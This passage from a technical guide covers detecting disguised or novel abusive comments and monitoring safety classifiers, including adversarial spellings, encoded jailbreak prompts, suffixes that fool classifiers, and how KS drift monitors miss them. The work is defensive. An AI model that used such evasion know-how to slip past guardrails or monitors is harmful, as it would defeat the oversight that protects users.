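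This is weaker evidence about hidden abuse than it seems. Only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the 2,415 successful changes made a harmless comment look toxic. A model that called every comment harmless would have been right on at least that share. Switching off the head has a similar effect, because the head mainly recognises toxic comments. When half of the ordinary test comments were toxic, switching it off lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. On ToxiGen, where the texts were about evenly divided, switching off one head recovered only about 24% of the altered texts.

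Recovery on ToxiGen also varied by target group, from 10 points for statements about Chinese people to 43 for those about Native Americans, though some groups had few examples. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest monitoring the vulnerable heads while the classifier runs, which could provide a novelty score for disguised text. They haven't tested this, and it would require access to the classifier's internals.

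### Scoring the comment before and after repair

A builder can also look for disguise directly by normalising the comment, which means rewriting unusual spellings and characters in their ordinary form. The classifier scores both versions, and a large difference suggests that the unusual wording was hiding something. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses a version of this method that replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning. If X is the original text, X′ the rewritten one and y the label the classifier gave to X, the method flags the text when

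f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

where f(X)_y is the classifier's confidence in that label. The builder sets γ according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

For hidden abuse, only a rise in the toxicity score matters. The scores in this table are invented, and γ is 0.3.

| Comment | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a complete idoit" | 0.15 | 0.94 | Yes |
| "My docter was lovely" | 0.03 | 0.02 | No |
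| "Gonnae no dae that" (Scots for "don't do that"), with "dae" changed to "die" | 0.10 | 0.55 | Yes, wrongly |
| "What a complete grelbin" | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| "Typical snowflake, crying again" | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |

The method ignores most accidental typos because correcting them doesn't make a harmless comment toxic. It misses invented insults, which have no standard form to restore, and everyday words used in a hateful sense, which are already spelled correctly.

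The accuracy of a method that repairs disguised words depends on the quality of the repair. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct words with swapped letters by choosing a common word with a similar spelling. They restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. They point out that a wrong but fluent correction can do more harm than the misspelling, because it changes the meaning and leaves no sign that anything was odd.

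Correcting only look-alike and invisible characters is easier. In *NormDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written documents, this raised recall to 56% and 62% on the two kinds of text with such edits and left it unchanged on the others. But applying the corrections everywhere also changed characters in people's web addresses, code and names. A platform can limit the damage by using the corrected text only to calculate a second score and showing moderators the original. Most of the extra computation then comes from running the classifier a second time.

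### Counting characters per token

Measuring how irregular the characters are requires less computation. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, divide the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. In one of their examples, 613 characters of English take up 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, while the same passage in a simple cipher takes up 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they flag any text that averages less than 2.92 characters per token.

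A threshold on the average number of characters per token separated ordinary chatbot prompts from encoded ones with more than 99% accuracy. The check requires almost no extra computation, because a language model has to tokenize the text anyway. But the encoded prompts were encoded in full, while an abusive comment may contain a single altered word. For example, "What a complete idiot" has 21 characters and, if each word is one token, averages 5.25 characters per token. If swapping two letters splits "idiot" into three tokens, the average falls to 21/6, or 3.5, which is still above the threshold.

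Zychlinski and Kainan suggest averaging the number of characters per token over a short sliding window, and give one example with a window of five tokens. In the altered comment, the last five tokens cover 17 characters, counting spaces, for an average of 3.4. Only a three-token window, which covers just the altered word and averages 2.0, would trigger an alarm. A window that short would also flag unusual surnames and typing errors.

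Zhu and colleagues tried to detect individual misspelt words. Using the number of pieces per character achieved an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75, and adding word rarity and a language model's predictions raised it to between 0.77 and 0.81. The errors were artificial and none was meant to hide abuse, so these figures measure how well the methods detect odd spelling in general.

### Comparing two different classifiers

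Two classifiers that process text differently may not fail on the same disguise. Kurita and colleagues averaged the toxicity scores of BERT, which processes word pieces, and the classifier built on their denoising autoencoder, which processes characters. Averaging raised recall on disguised Wikipedia comments to 0.725, from about 0.60 for either model alone, without adversarial training. But F1 fell slightly, and AUROC for telling toxic from harmless comments rose only to 0.921, from 0.918 for the better model. Most of the extra recall therefore came from labelling more comments toxic in general.

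To get a novelty score, a builder would use the difference between the two classifiers' scores instead of the average. This only works if the classifiers make different mistakes. In Kang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service got 84% right on one pattern, compared with 66% for Google's, but Google's got 77% right on another, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. None of the nine detectors exceeded 59% on a third pattern, and comparing them would help little if they all made the same mistake. The method requires running two models on every comment, and the models will disagree about some familiar comments too, when those comments divide readers.

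### Typos, dialect and learners' English

Far more people misspell words by accident than to hide abuse. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a day, including 1,500 harmless ones with typing errors or dialect spellings and 30 with disguised abuse. If an irregularity score flags 70% of each group, it flags 1,050 harmless comments and 21 abusive ones. Before sending these to moderators, the platform could convert them to standard spelling and keep only those whose toxicity score then rises sharply. If that happens for 2% of the harmless comments and 70% of the abusive ones, about 21 harmless and 15 abusive comments remain. This second step loses about six abusive comments but reduces the number moderators must review from 1,071 to about 36.

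Dialect spellings are a harder problem than typing errors because the same people use them every day. Half the words in "Gonnae no dae that" would be missing from most collections of English news comments. A spelling corrector trained on standard English may also change dialect words into unrelated ones, so even the second step can repeatedly flag comments from the same community. Adding harmless dialect comments to the reference set and dialect words to the corrector's dictionary should reduce this.

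Learners of English often spell every word correctly but choose an unexpected word or word order. This barely changes the number of characters per token but can raise perplexity, so a perplexity score is more likely to mistake their writing for disguised text. Characters per token is more of a problem for people who write in other scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan found it much harder to tell ordinary Chinese and Arabic from encoded English by this measure. They suggest using a second tokenizer to identify such scripts first, but they didn't test disguised text in those scripts.

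None of the figures from Zhu and colleagues or Zychlinski and Kainan measures false alarms on dialect or learners' English, so developers have to test for these separately, especially where a false alarm harms the writer more than a missed insult would harm readers.

### Finding coded hate

Recent work on coded hate mostly gives a language model extra knowledge instead of measuring novelty. *Cracking the Code* (2025) describes common rhetorical strategies for implying hatred without stating it and gives these descriptions to a language model that judges the text. This consistently improved detection on Chinese and English datasets. Such strategies may change more slowly than the words used, so a list of them could stay useful longer than a list of terms.

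*IYKYK* (2025) tests whether language models can recognise and explain the in-group language of extremists, using experts' judgements of which words belong to it. It also describes a 2023 study in which Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of antisemitic dogwhistles, expressions with a hidden meaning for insiders. Language models explained these better when the prompt included extra help, such as a definition of a dogwhistle. De Kock (2024) identified in-group words by who used them and when. The text of a single comment doesn't include that information, but a platform has it and can check whether an everyday word has suddenly become common among accounts with many removed comments.

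Even when told what to look for, current models have to trade missed coded language against false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) gave several language models a definition and examples of coded language, then asked them to find it in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most but raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. The reviewers were disguising opinions on topics such as food, so the test doesn't show how well the models would find coded hate. A platform could measure this trade-off on its own comments by mixing coded and innocent uses of the same words, so that a model can't succeed by flagging the words alone.

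## Testing a novelty score and setting its threshold

The choice of test texts can affect a novelty score's published result more than the choice of detector. Two teams tested detectors on offensive tweets from the same collection, which one team calls OffensEval and the other OLID. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.994 for T3, their detector built from neighbourhood measures, while Cao and colleagues got no higher than 0.559 with default settings, little better than guessing.

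### Why the two tests disagree

Ganguly and colleagues took their offensive texts from Twitter and their harmless ones from a collection of chatbot requests. A detector that could tell a tweet from a chatbot request would score almost perfectly, even if it couldn't recognise abuse. Cao and colleagues took both kinds of text from the same collection, so recognising a tweet was no help. They also fitted their detectors to all 641 tweets, including the 21 offensive ones, which were unlabelled, so an offensive tweet could look familiar because similar ones were in the fitting data.

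This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither team tested it. Both teams ran a plain nearest-neighbour score (kNN), which allows a rough comparison. The table gives AUROC, and the figures for a shared source are the best Cao and colleagues got with any of eight embedding models.

| Tweets | kNN, harmless texts from the same source | kNN, harmless texts from another source | T3, harmless texts from another source |
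|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.559 | 0.803 | 0.994 |
| Davidson | 0.642 | 0.772 | 0.991 |

kNN did much better when the harmless texts came from another source. The embedding models also differed, and the teams may have counted different tweets as harmful, so the design may not explain the whole gap. The unlabelled offensive tweets probably matter less than the source. Cao and colleagues found offensive tweets scattered among ordinary ones, so few would have had another offensive tweet as a close neighbour.

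T3's results on other collections fit the same explanation. When the harmful texts were also chatbot requests, its AUROC with the one-class SVM was 0.580 on XSTest, 0.608 on BeaverTails, 0.759 on MaliciousInstruct, 0.810 on HarmBench, 0.862 on JailbreakBench and 0.958 on AdvBench, all lower than on tweets. However, harmful requests are often politely worded, so they may simply be harder to recognise than insults.

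In one partial control, described in the paper's appendices, the safe and toxic prompts came from different parts of the same collection, OR-Bench. T3's AUROC was 0.934, well above chance, so T3 can detect more than a change of source, at least in chatbot prompts. The hh-rlhf test, where T3 failed, also used a single source, but the profanity in its safe responses could explain that failure. Another test took its harmful prompts from WildGuardMix and its safe texts from the team's usual chatbot data, although WildGuardMix also has prompts labelled harmless. This test therefore has the same weakness as the one on tweets.

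Trained classifiers can rely on the source too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal features of a language model. Of the 50 most important features in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 were dataset shortcuts, which stopped being useful when the researchers held out a whole dataset. Six of the 14 separated malicious from harmless prompts well on the full data, so a check on that data wouldn't have exposed them. In a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 features were shortcuts. Removing the directions that identified each dataset helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

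### An experiment that would settle it

OffensEval contains both harmless and offensive tweets, so a researcher could change one part of the design at a time. In every row below, the texts to detect are the same offensive tweets.

| Reference set | Harmless texts in the test | What a high AUROC would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot requests | Chatbot requests | The detector recognises abuse, or only tweets |
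| Chatbot requests | Harmless tweets | It recognises abuse, although all the tweets are unfamiliar |
| Harmless tweets | Harmless tweets | It recognises abuse within one source |
| Harmless tweets plus 3% offensive ones | Harmless tweets | It still does so with some abuse in the reference set |

The top row is T3's published test. If T3's AUROC fell from 0.99 to about 0.5 in the next row, its success on tweets would be due to the source. An AUROC near 0.99 would refute that explanation. The difference between the last two rows would measure the effect of the unlabelled offensive tweets.

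The researcher should run both kNN and T3 on offensive and harmless tweets matched for length. T3's scores depend on the other texts in the batch, so about 3% of each batch should be offensive. With 1,000 offensive and 4,000 harmless tweets, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.01, compared with about 0.07 with the 21 offensive tweets in *TAD-Bench*.

### A test protocol

A builder can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the test before looking at any results.

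1. Fix the reference set, the embedding model and all settings, and record the date of the newest reference comment.
2. Set aside two more groups of familiar comments from the same site and months, one for choosing the threshold and one for measuring false alarms. Keep each discussion thread within a single group, so that replies to the same comment don't make the test too easy.
3. Collect unfamiliar comments in three separate sets, each with toxic and harmless examples from the same source.
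4. Run the toxicity classifier on every comment and record whether its answer was right.
5. Report the results for each set separately, and for toxic and harmless comments within it.

| Unfamiliar set | What stays the same | Example of a harmless comment to include |
|---|---|---|
| Later months | Site | A complaint about a newly elected politician |
| New community | Months | Friendly game chat |
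| New kind of abuse | Site and months | "Everyone go and leave her bakery five stars" |

Each set changes one thing, so a poor result suggests which change caused it. The builder has to remove every example of the new kind of abuse from both the classifier's training data and the reference set. Without the harmless examples, a detector that flags everything new would look good at detecting new abuse.

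*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a similar plan for a guardrail, a model that screens the text going into or out of an AI system. It uses a separate test set, drawn from real traffic, for each of six new threats. The test sets exclude the 30 or more examples that the team used to teach the guardrail about each threat. Where the traffic contained too few harmless cases, the team added some of its own. This is sensible, but a detector might recognise the added cases by their style, so a builder should report results with and without them.

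Some detectors need examples of unfamiliar text for training or tuning. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) point out in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that the outliers that appear in use may differ from those used to build the detector. Their test for image detectors therefore uses one dataset of familiar examples, a second of outliers for tuning, and a third of different outliers for the final test. For comments, a builder could tune the detector on game chat and test it on a cookery forum.

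A builder with several labelled datasets can also hold out each one in turn. *CorrectGuard* (2026) does this for a model that predicts whether a guardrail's decision is correct. Each round uses one whole dataset only for testing and the others for training and tuning, so overlap between training and test data can't inflate the result. But datasets differ in source, date and labelling rules all at once, so this can't replace the three separate sets.

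The builder also needs a random sample of current comments, because collections assembled for research can be misleading. *HateDay* (2024), which built a hate speech dataset representing a single day on Twitter, found that standard academic test sets greatly overestimate how well models work on real posts. But a random sample can't replace the other sets. If 0.5% of comments are novel, a sample of 2,000 contains only about ten of them, too few to measure the detection rate. The sample is more useful for estimating how common novel comments are and how many alarms the detector will raise.

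### Does the score predict errors?

A platform usually wants a novelty score because it suspects that the classifier makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises researchers who say they want to catch a classifier's errors but test only whether the score identifies outliers. It argues that they should test whether the score catches that particular classifier's errors.

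The usual test can penalise a detector for useful behaviour. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) notes that the test counts every familiar image as one the detector should accept, including images that the classifier gets wrong. A detector therefore scores lower if it flags those images, and also if it accepts an unfamiliar image that the classifier handles well.

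Suppose a classifier makes 120 mistakes on 1,000 comments, 60 on the 800 familiar comments and 60 on the 200 unfamiliar ones. Two detectors each flag 200 comments for review.

| Detector | Unfamiliar comments flagged | Familiar comments flagged | Errors among the 800 comments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 60 (7.5%) |
| B | 100, including all 60 errors | 100, including 40 errors | 20 (2.5%) |

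A builder who compared the two detectors by AUROC for novelty would choose detector A because it identifies unfamiliar text perfectly, even though detector B leaves only a third as many mistakes.

To measure this on real data, the builder removes the comments with the highest novelty scores, calculates the classifier's error rate on the rest, and repeats this with different numbers of comments removed. The result is a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of comments that remain and risk is the error rate among them. Abbas and colleagues drew such curves for a mixture of Civil Comments and ToxiGen. The 20% of texts that their detector scored highest included 60% of the unfamiliar texts, compared with 34% for DICE, an earlier method, and about 20% for random removal. Removing texts by their Energy score hardly reduced the error rate.

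A simpler summary is the AUROC for errors, which is the chance that a random misclassified comment scores higher than a random correctly classified one. The builder should report it next to the AUROC for novelty. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, because a real system receives both. A score can work on each group separately but still rank most familiar errors below harmless unfamiliar text, and separate tests can miss this.

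Researchers disagree about whether detecting new kinds of text or finding likely errors matters more. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that confidence scores measure uncertainty and feature-based scores measure distance, neither of which is the same as being out-of-distribution. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that happens to have a feature distinguishing the two animals. They argue that bigger models and outlier exposure don't fix this, because the classifier never learned what makes something neither a cat nor a dog. This is a strong objection to using confidence to detect new kinds of text. It matters less to a platform that only wants to find likely errors, although a confidence score would also miss the aeroplane error.

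### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when novel comments are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million comments, of which 5,000 are novel, and its detector catches 95% of the novel ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 4,750 true alarms and 49,750 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is only 8.7%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, there would be 4,975 false alarms and precision would be 48.8%.

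In general, if π is the share of comments that are novel, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4,750 | 49,750 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 4,750 | 4,975 | 48.8% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,975 | 37.6% |
| 95% | 0.053% | 4,750 | 527 | 90.0% |

The third row is more realistic than the second because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces detection. To reach 90% precision without detecting less, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one familiar comment in 1,900.

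In these figures, a harmless comment about a new hobby counts as a true alarm. If one novel comment in ten is abusive, about 475 of the 54,500 alarms in the top row (0.9%) are for abusive novel comments. The builder should therefore calculate precision separately for novelty, abuse and classifier errors.

The test set must also be large enough to measure such low rates. With 1,000 familiar comments and a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the builder expects five false alarms, and the standard error of the measured rate is 0.22 percentage points. With 20,000 comments, the standard error falls to 0.05 points.

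The two definitions of FPR95 can also lead to very different estimates of precision. Ganguly and colleagues define it as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but some of their figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass. Their OR-Bench test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The published values of 22.17% and 25.17% for T3 match 133 and 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to either. Another test used 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and its value of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46.

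If the 2.0% for OffensEval follows the same pattern, T3 caught 98% of the offensive tweets with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would give a precision of 9.0% on the imaginary platform. Under the stated definition, T3 would have caught 95% with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and its precision there would be 19.3%.

### Setting the threshold from familiar comments

A builder with no examples of novel text can still control the false-alarm rate. The builder scores the familiar comments set aside for this purpose and puts the threshold at the score that only the acceptable share of them reach. With 20,000 comments and a target rate of 0.5%, the threshold is the 100th highest score.

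If new familiar comments come from the same distribution as the n comments used to set the threshold, and no scores are tied, the chance that a new one exceeds the r-th highest of the n scores is r/(n + 1). Here that is 100/20,001, almost exactly 0.5%. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it works for perplexity, kNN or any other novelty score. The n comments must come from outside the reference set. A reference comment has a kNN distance of 0 from itself, so reusing the reference set would make the threshold too low.

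This method controls only the false-alarm rate, and only on average. It doesn't show how many novel comments the detector will catch. The builder still has to check the false-alarm rate for each community and reset the threshold on newer comments as harmless language changes.

### Setting it from review capacity

If moderators can check 2,000 comments out of a million, the builder can set the threshold so that the detector flags 2,000. This needs no labels, but it limits how many novel comments the platform can find. If 5,000 of the million comments are novel, even a perfect detector would send only 40% of them to moderators.

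*NaijaHate* (2024) measured this trade-off for hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, which had about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. It used a trained hate speech classifier, but setting a threshold for a novelty score involves the same trade-off. Reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores meant reading 9,200 a day, which the paper considers feasible for a small team. This was 60 times more efficient than reviewing tweets at random. A random 1% of tweets would contain about 1% of the hateful ones, so the top 1% must have contained roughly 60%. To find 76% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have had to read 10% of all tweets, or 92,000 a day. The additional 82,800 reviews would have found only about 16% of the hateful tweets.

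A fixed quota also flags the same number of comments whether or not anything has changed. On a quiet day, it sends ordinary comments to moderators. During a surge of new abuse, the threshold rises and the detector lets through comments it would have flagged the day before.

### Setting it from costs

The builder can also choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. This requires each candidate threshold's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and an estimate of how many unnecessary reviews the platform would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose three thresholds give these results on the million comments, with loss measured in unnecessary reviews.

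| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 50,000 | 52,250 | **74,750** |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 10,950 | **19,950** | 109,950 |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | **3,495** | 25,995 | 250,995 |

For example, the medium threshold misses 1,000 novel comments and raises 9,950 false alarms, so its weighted error total is 19,950 if a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms. The best choice in each column is in bold. The low threshold may suit a platform where threats are a concern, while the high one may suit a platform that mostly receives new slang.

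If missing an error is ten times as bad as reviewing a comment unnecessarily, a comment is worth reviewing when the chance that the classifier has it wrong exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A novelty score isn't a probability, so the builder has to label a sample of comments in each range of scores to find where that chance reaches 9%. Missing a novel comment does little harm if the classifier scores it correctly, so it is better to count missed errors than missed novel comments, and to give a missed threat more weight than a missed joke.

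### What AUROC can hide

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would flag more comments than anyone could review, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly at a usable threshold. Suppose detectors C and D both have an AUROC of 0.9. Detector C scores 80% of novel comments above every familiar one and mixes the other 20% evenly among the familiar comments. Detector D scores every novel comment above the lowest-scoring 80% of familiar ones but mixes them evenly with the remaining 20%. The last two rows of the table apply to the platform with 5,000 novel comments in a million.

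| Measure | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR95 | 75% | 19% |
| Novel comments caught at 0.5% false alarms | 4,005 | 125 |
| Precision at 0.5% false alarms | 44.6% | 2.5% |

FPR95 ranks D above C because C performs poorly on the last 20% of novel comments, but D is almost useless at the false-alarm rate the platform can handle. The most useful figure to report is therefore the detection rate at the false-alarm rate or review budget the platform expects to use.

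In Ganguly and colleagues' results, kNN had a respectable AUROC of 0.803 on OffensEval, but its FPR95 was 90%. This means it either flagged 90% of safe texts to catch 95% of the tweets, or caught only 10% of the tweets at a 5% false alarm rate. On the Davidson tweets, OpenAI's moderation service had a slightly higher AUROC than PolyGuard (0.893 against 0.879) but a far worse FPR95 (91% against 22%).

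A very poor FPR95 can also result from how researchers convert a model's answers into scores. Llama Guard 3 had an FPR95 of 100% on OffensEval when the team gave fixed scores to its "safe" and "unsafe" answers. With so few distinct scores, no threshold came close to the 95% target without letting everything through or flagging everything. When the team used the model's probabilities instead, FPR95 fell to 70%.

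*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) also objects that AUROC and FPR95 ignore how far apart the scores of ordinary and novel comments are. Suppose the threshold is 1.00 and all novel comments score 1.10. One detector gives ordinary comments scores around 0.50, and another gives them 0.99. Both have an AUROC of 1 and no false alarms. If a small change in the platform's language then raises every ordinary score by 0.02, the first detector still raises no false alarms, but the second flags every ordinary comment. A builder can check for this by plotting the scores of ordinary and novel comments and counting how many more ordinary comments the detector would flag if the threshold were slightly lower.

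## Watching for drift and updating the classifier

A small change in a platform's language may leave every individual comment's novelty score looking normal. It can still be detected in the average score of a large batch, because averaging reduces the random variation between comments and preserves any consistent shift. Suppose new comments score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than reference comments. The AUROC for telling one new comment from one reference comment is then 0.56, barely better than guessing. But with 1,000 comments in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 0.045 standard deviations, so the shift is about 4.5 times its standard error.

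A batch test shows that the mix of comments has changed, but not which comments are new or whether the toxicity classifier misclassifies them. The platform therefore needs further checks before it updates anything.

### Three ways to compare batches

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two sets of scores. For every possible cut-off s, the builder calculates the share of old scores at or below s, F_old(s), and the same share of new scores, F_new(s). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

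D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

If 70% of old comments but only 58% of new ones have toxicity scores of 0.2 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other cut-off, D is 0.12. Whether that is a lot depends on the sample sizes. With n old and m new scores, two samples from the same distribution exceed this value only about 5% of the time:

1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

For two samples of 100 comments, this critical value is 0.19, so a gap of 0.12 could easily be chance. For two samples of 1,000, it is 0.06, and the same gap is strong evidence of a change.

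The KS test needs a single number per comment. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings, using a measure of similarity, k, like the kernel in a one-class SVM:

MMD² = (average k between old comments) + (average k between new comments) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new comment)

If comments in each batch have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other but only 0.50 to comments in the other batch, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.00, or 0.20. If all three averages are 0.60, it is 0. To decide what counts as large, the builder repeatedly shuffles all the comments into two random groups, recalculating MMD² each time, and raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of about 1,000 shuffled ones. Two batches of 1,000 comments each contain about two million pairs to compare, so MMD takes much more computation than KS.

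Jensen-Shannon distance compares frequencies, such as how often each short sequence of letters occurs. If P and Q are the old and new frequencies and M is their average, the distance is

√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two batches of text is 0 when their feature frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no features in common. If one feature's share rises from 10% to 30%, and everything else falls from 90% to 70%, the distance is 0.22. If a new insult accounts for one in 1,000 letter sequences and nothing else changes, the distance is only 0.02, so a measure of the whole text is a poor way to detect one new word.

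### Finding out whether a change matters

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect such changes in photographs and handwritten digits. Testing the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall. A toxicity classifier already scores every comment, so running a KS test on those scores takes almost no extra computation. But different texts can get the same score. If a new insult scores 0.1, as thousands of harmless comments do, it hardly changes the distribution of scores.

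Rabanser and colleagues also tested a domain classifier, which learns to tell old examples from new ones. It trains on half of each batch and is tested on the other half. If the two batches come from the same distribution, its accuracy should be about 50%. On 1,000 test comments, half from each batch, 54% accuracy would be 2.5 standard errors above that.

The domain classifier can also help check whether the change in language has made the toxicity classifier less accurate. The builder ranks the comments by how confidently the domain classifier identifies them as new, has people label those at the top, and measures the toxicity classifier's accuracy on them. At the German newspaper in March 2020, most comments near the top would probably have been about masks and shopping. If the toxicity classifier got those right, the newspaper could have ignored the alarm. This check is only a rule of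 thumb, because the most distinctive new comments aren't necessarily the ones the toxicity classifier gets wrong.

### A KS monitor on 800 simulated streams

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran a KS monitor on the scores of four classifiers that screen text for language models. Two were versions of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, and the others were Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The paper has a single author, and other researchers have not yet replicated its results.

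Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known attempts to trick chatbots, or prompts rewritten in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. After every new prompt, the monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Testing this often at the usual 5% critical value would cause many false alarms, so Leong ran 50 harmless streams through the monitor, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

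The monitor passed 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It never missed a change entirely, and all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor took about 94 prompts to detect the Singlish from Llama Guard's scores and 32 from DeBERTa's. For prompts with computer-generated suffixes designed to fool DeBERTa, detection took 28 prompts with Llama Guard's scores and 37 with DeBERTa's.

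These results are for an abrupt change from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a gradual change in slang. They show that the distribution of scores changed, but not that any classifier became less accurate. Some of the altered text was faulty because the language model that wrote the paraphrases and the Singlish sometimes refused, and its refusals stayed in the data. The false-alarm rates, from 2.0% to 9.5%, do not come from an independent test, because the streams used to set the threshold overlapped with those used to check it.

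A KS test needs much more data when the change affects only a small share of comments. If a share q of new comments differs from the old ones, the KS gap can't exceed q in the long run, even if every changed comment scores higher than every old one. For q = 4%, two equal samples need about 2,300 comments each before a gap that large reaches the 5% critical value. For q = 0.5%, they need about 148,000 each, or 15 days of traffic on a platform with 10,000 comments a day. In Leong's simulation with a window of 100, KS needed a share of at least 20% to detect a change in 80% of streams.

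A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is better suited to small, lasting changes because it doesn't discard earlier evidence after 100 comments. It keeps a running total, S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5), where z_t is how many standard deviations the latest score is above its usual level. Ordinary scores return the total to 0, while a lasting rise lets it build up. In the same simulation, CUSUM detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts.

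A KS monitor also raises false alarms when harmless traffic becomes more varied. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixture was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A platform whose users discuss football at weekends and politics during the week should therefore set its threshold on several complete weeks of comments.

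A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores can also miss attacks that fool that classifier. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. A monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected them in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. A monitor on Llama Guard's scores detected them in 14 of 40. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, so these figures aren't reliable estimates of detection rates, but they are a good reason to also monitor a second classifier's scores or the embeddings.

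### Conformal abstention

After an alarm, the platform could have its classifier abstain more often. It can use conformal prediction to decide when the classifier should abstain, based on a set of labelled comments called the calibration set.

1. For each calibration comment, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these values and pick the one that about 90% of them don't exceed. With 99 comments, this is the 90th smallest.
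3. For a new comment, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.
4. Decide automatically if exactly one label remains. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.40, so the classifier keeps a label only if 1 minus that label's score is at most 0.40. For a comment with a toxicity score of 0.95, this figure is 0.05 for "toxic" and 0.95 for "harmless", so the classifier keeps only "toxic". For a comment with a toxicity score of 0.55, the figures are 0.45 and 0.55, so it keeps neither label and abstains. If new comments come from the same distribution as the calibration set, coverage, the share of comments whose kept labels include the correct one, will be at least 90% on average.

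The guarantee fails when the distribution changes. The usual remedy is to give more weight to calibration comments that resemble the new ones. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, and its probabilities determine each calibration comment's weight. Leong limited these weights to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four safety classifiers, weighting the calibration examples had almost no effect. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but the logistic classifier had only a few hundred examples to learn from, so it could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example therefore looked nothing like the new ones and got the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have practically the same effect as no weights. The failure is hard to notice because the program runs without an error message.

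The table gives coverage for paraphrased harmful prompts, calculated from the published differences. The target was 0.90.

| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.910 | 0.395 | 0.785 |
| Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa-based) | 0.880 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.890 | 0.175 | 0.190 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.915 | 0.190 | 0.195 |

Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis improved coverage on known attempts to trick chatbots from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't test this on the other kinds of change. At 128 numbers, the reweighting failed again for both models.

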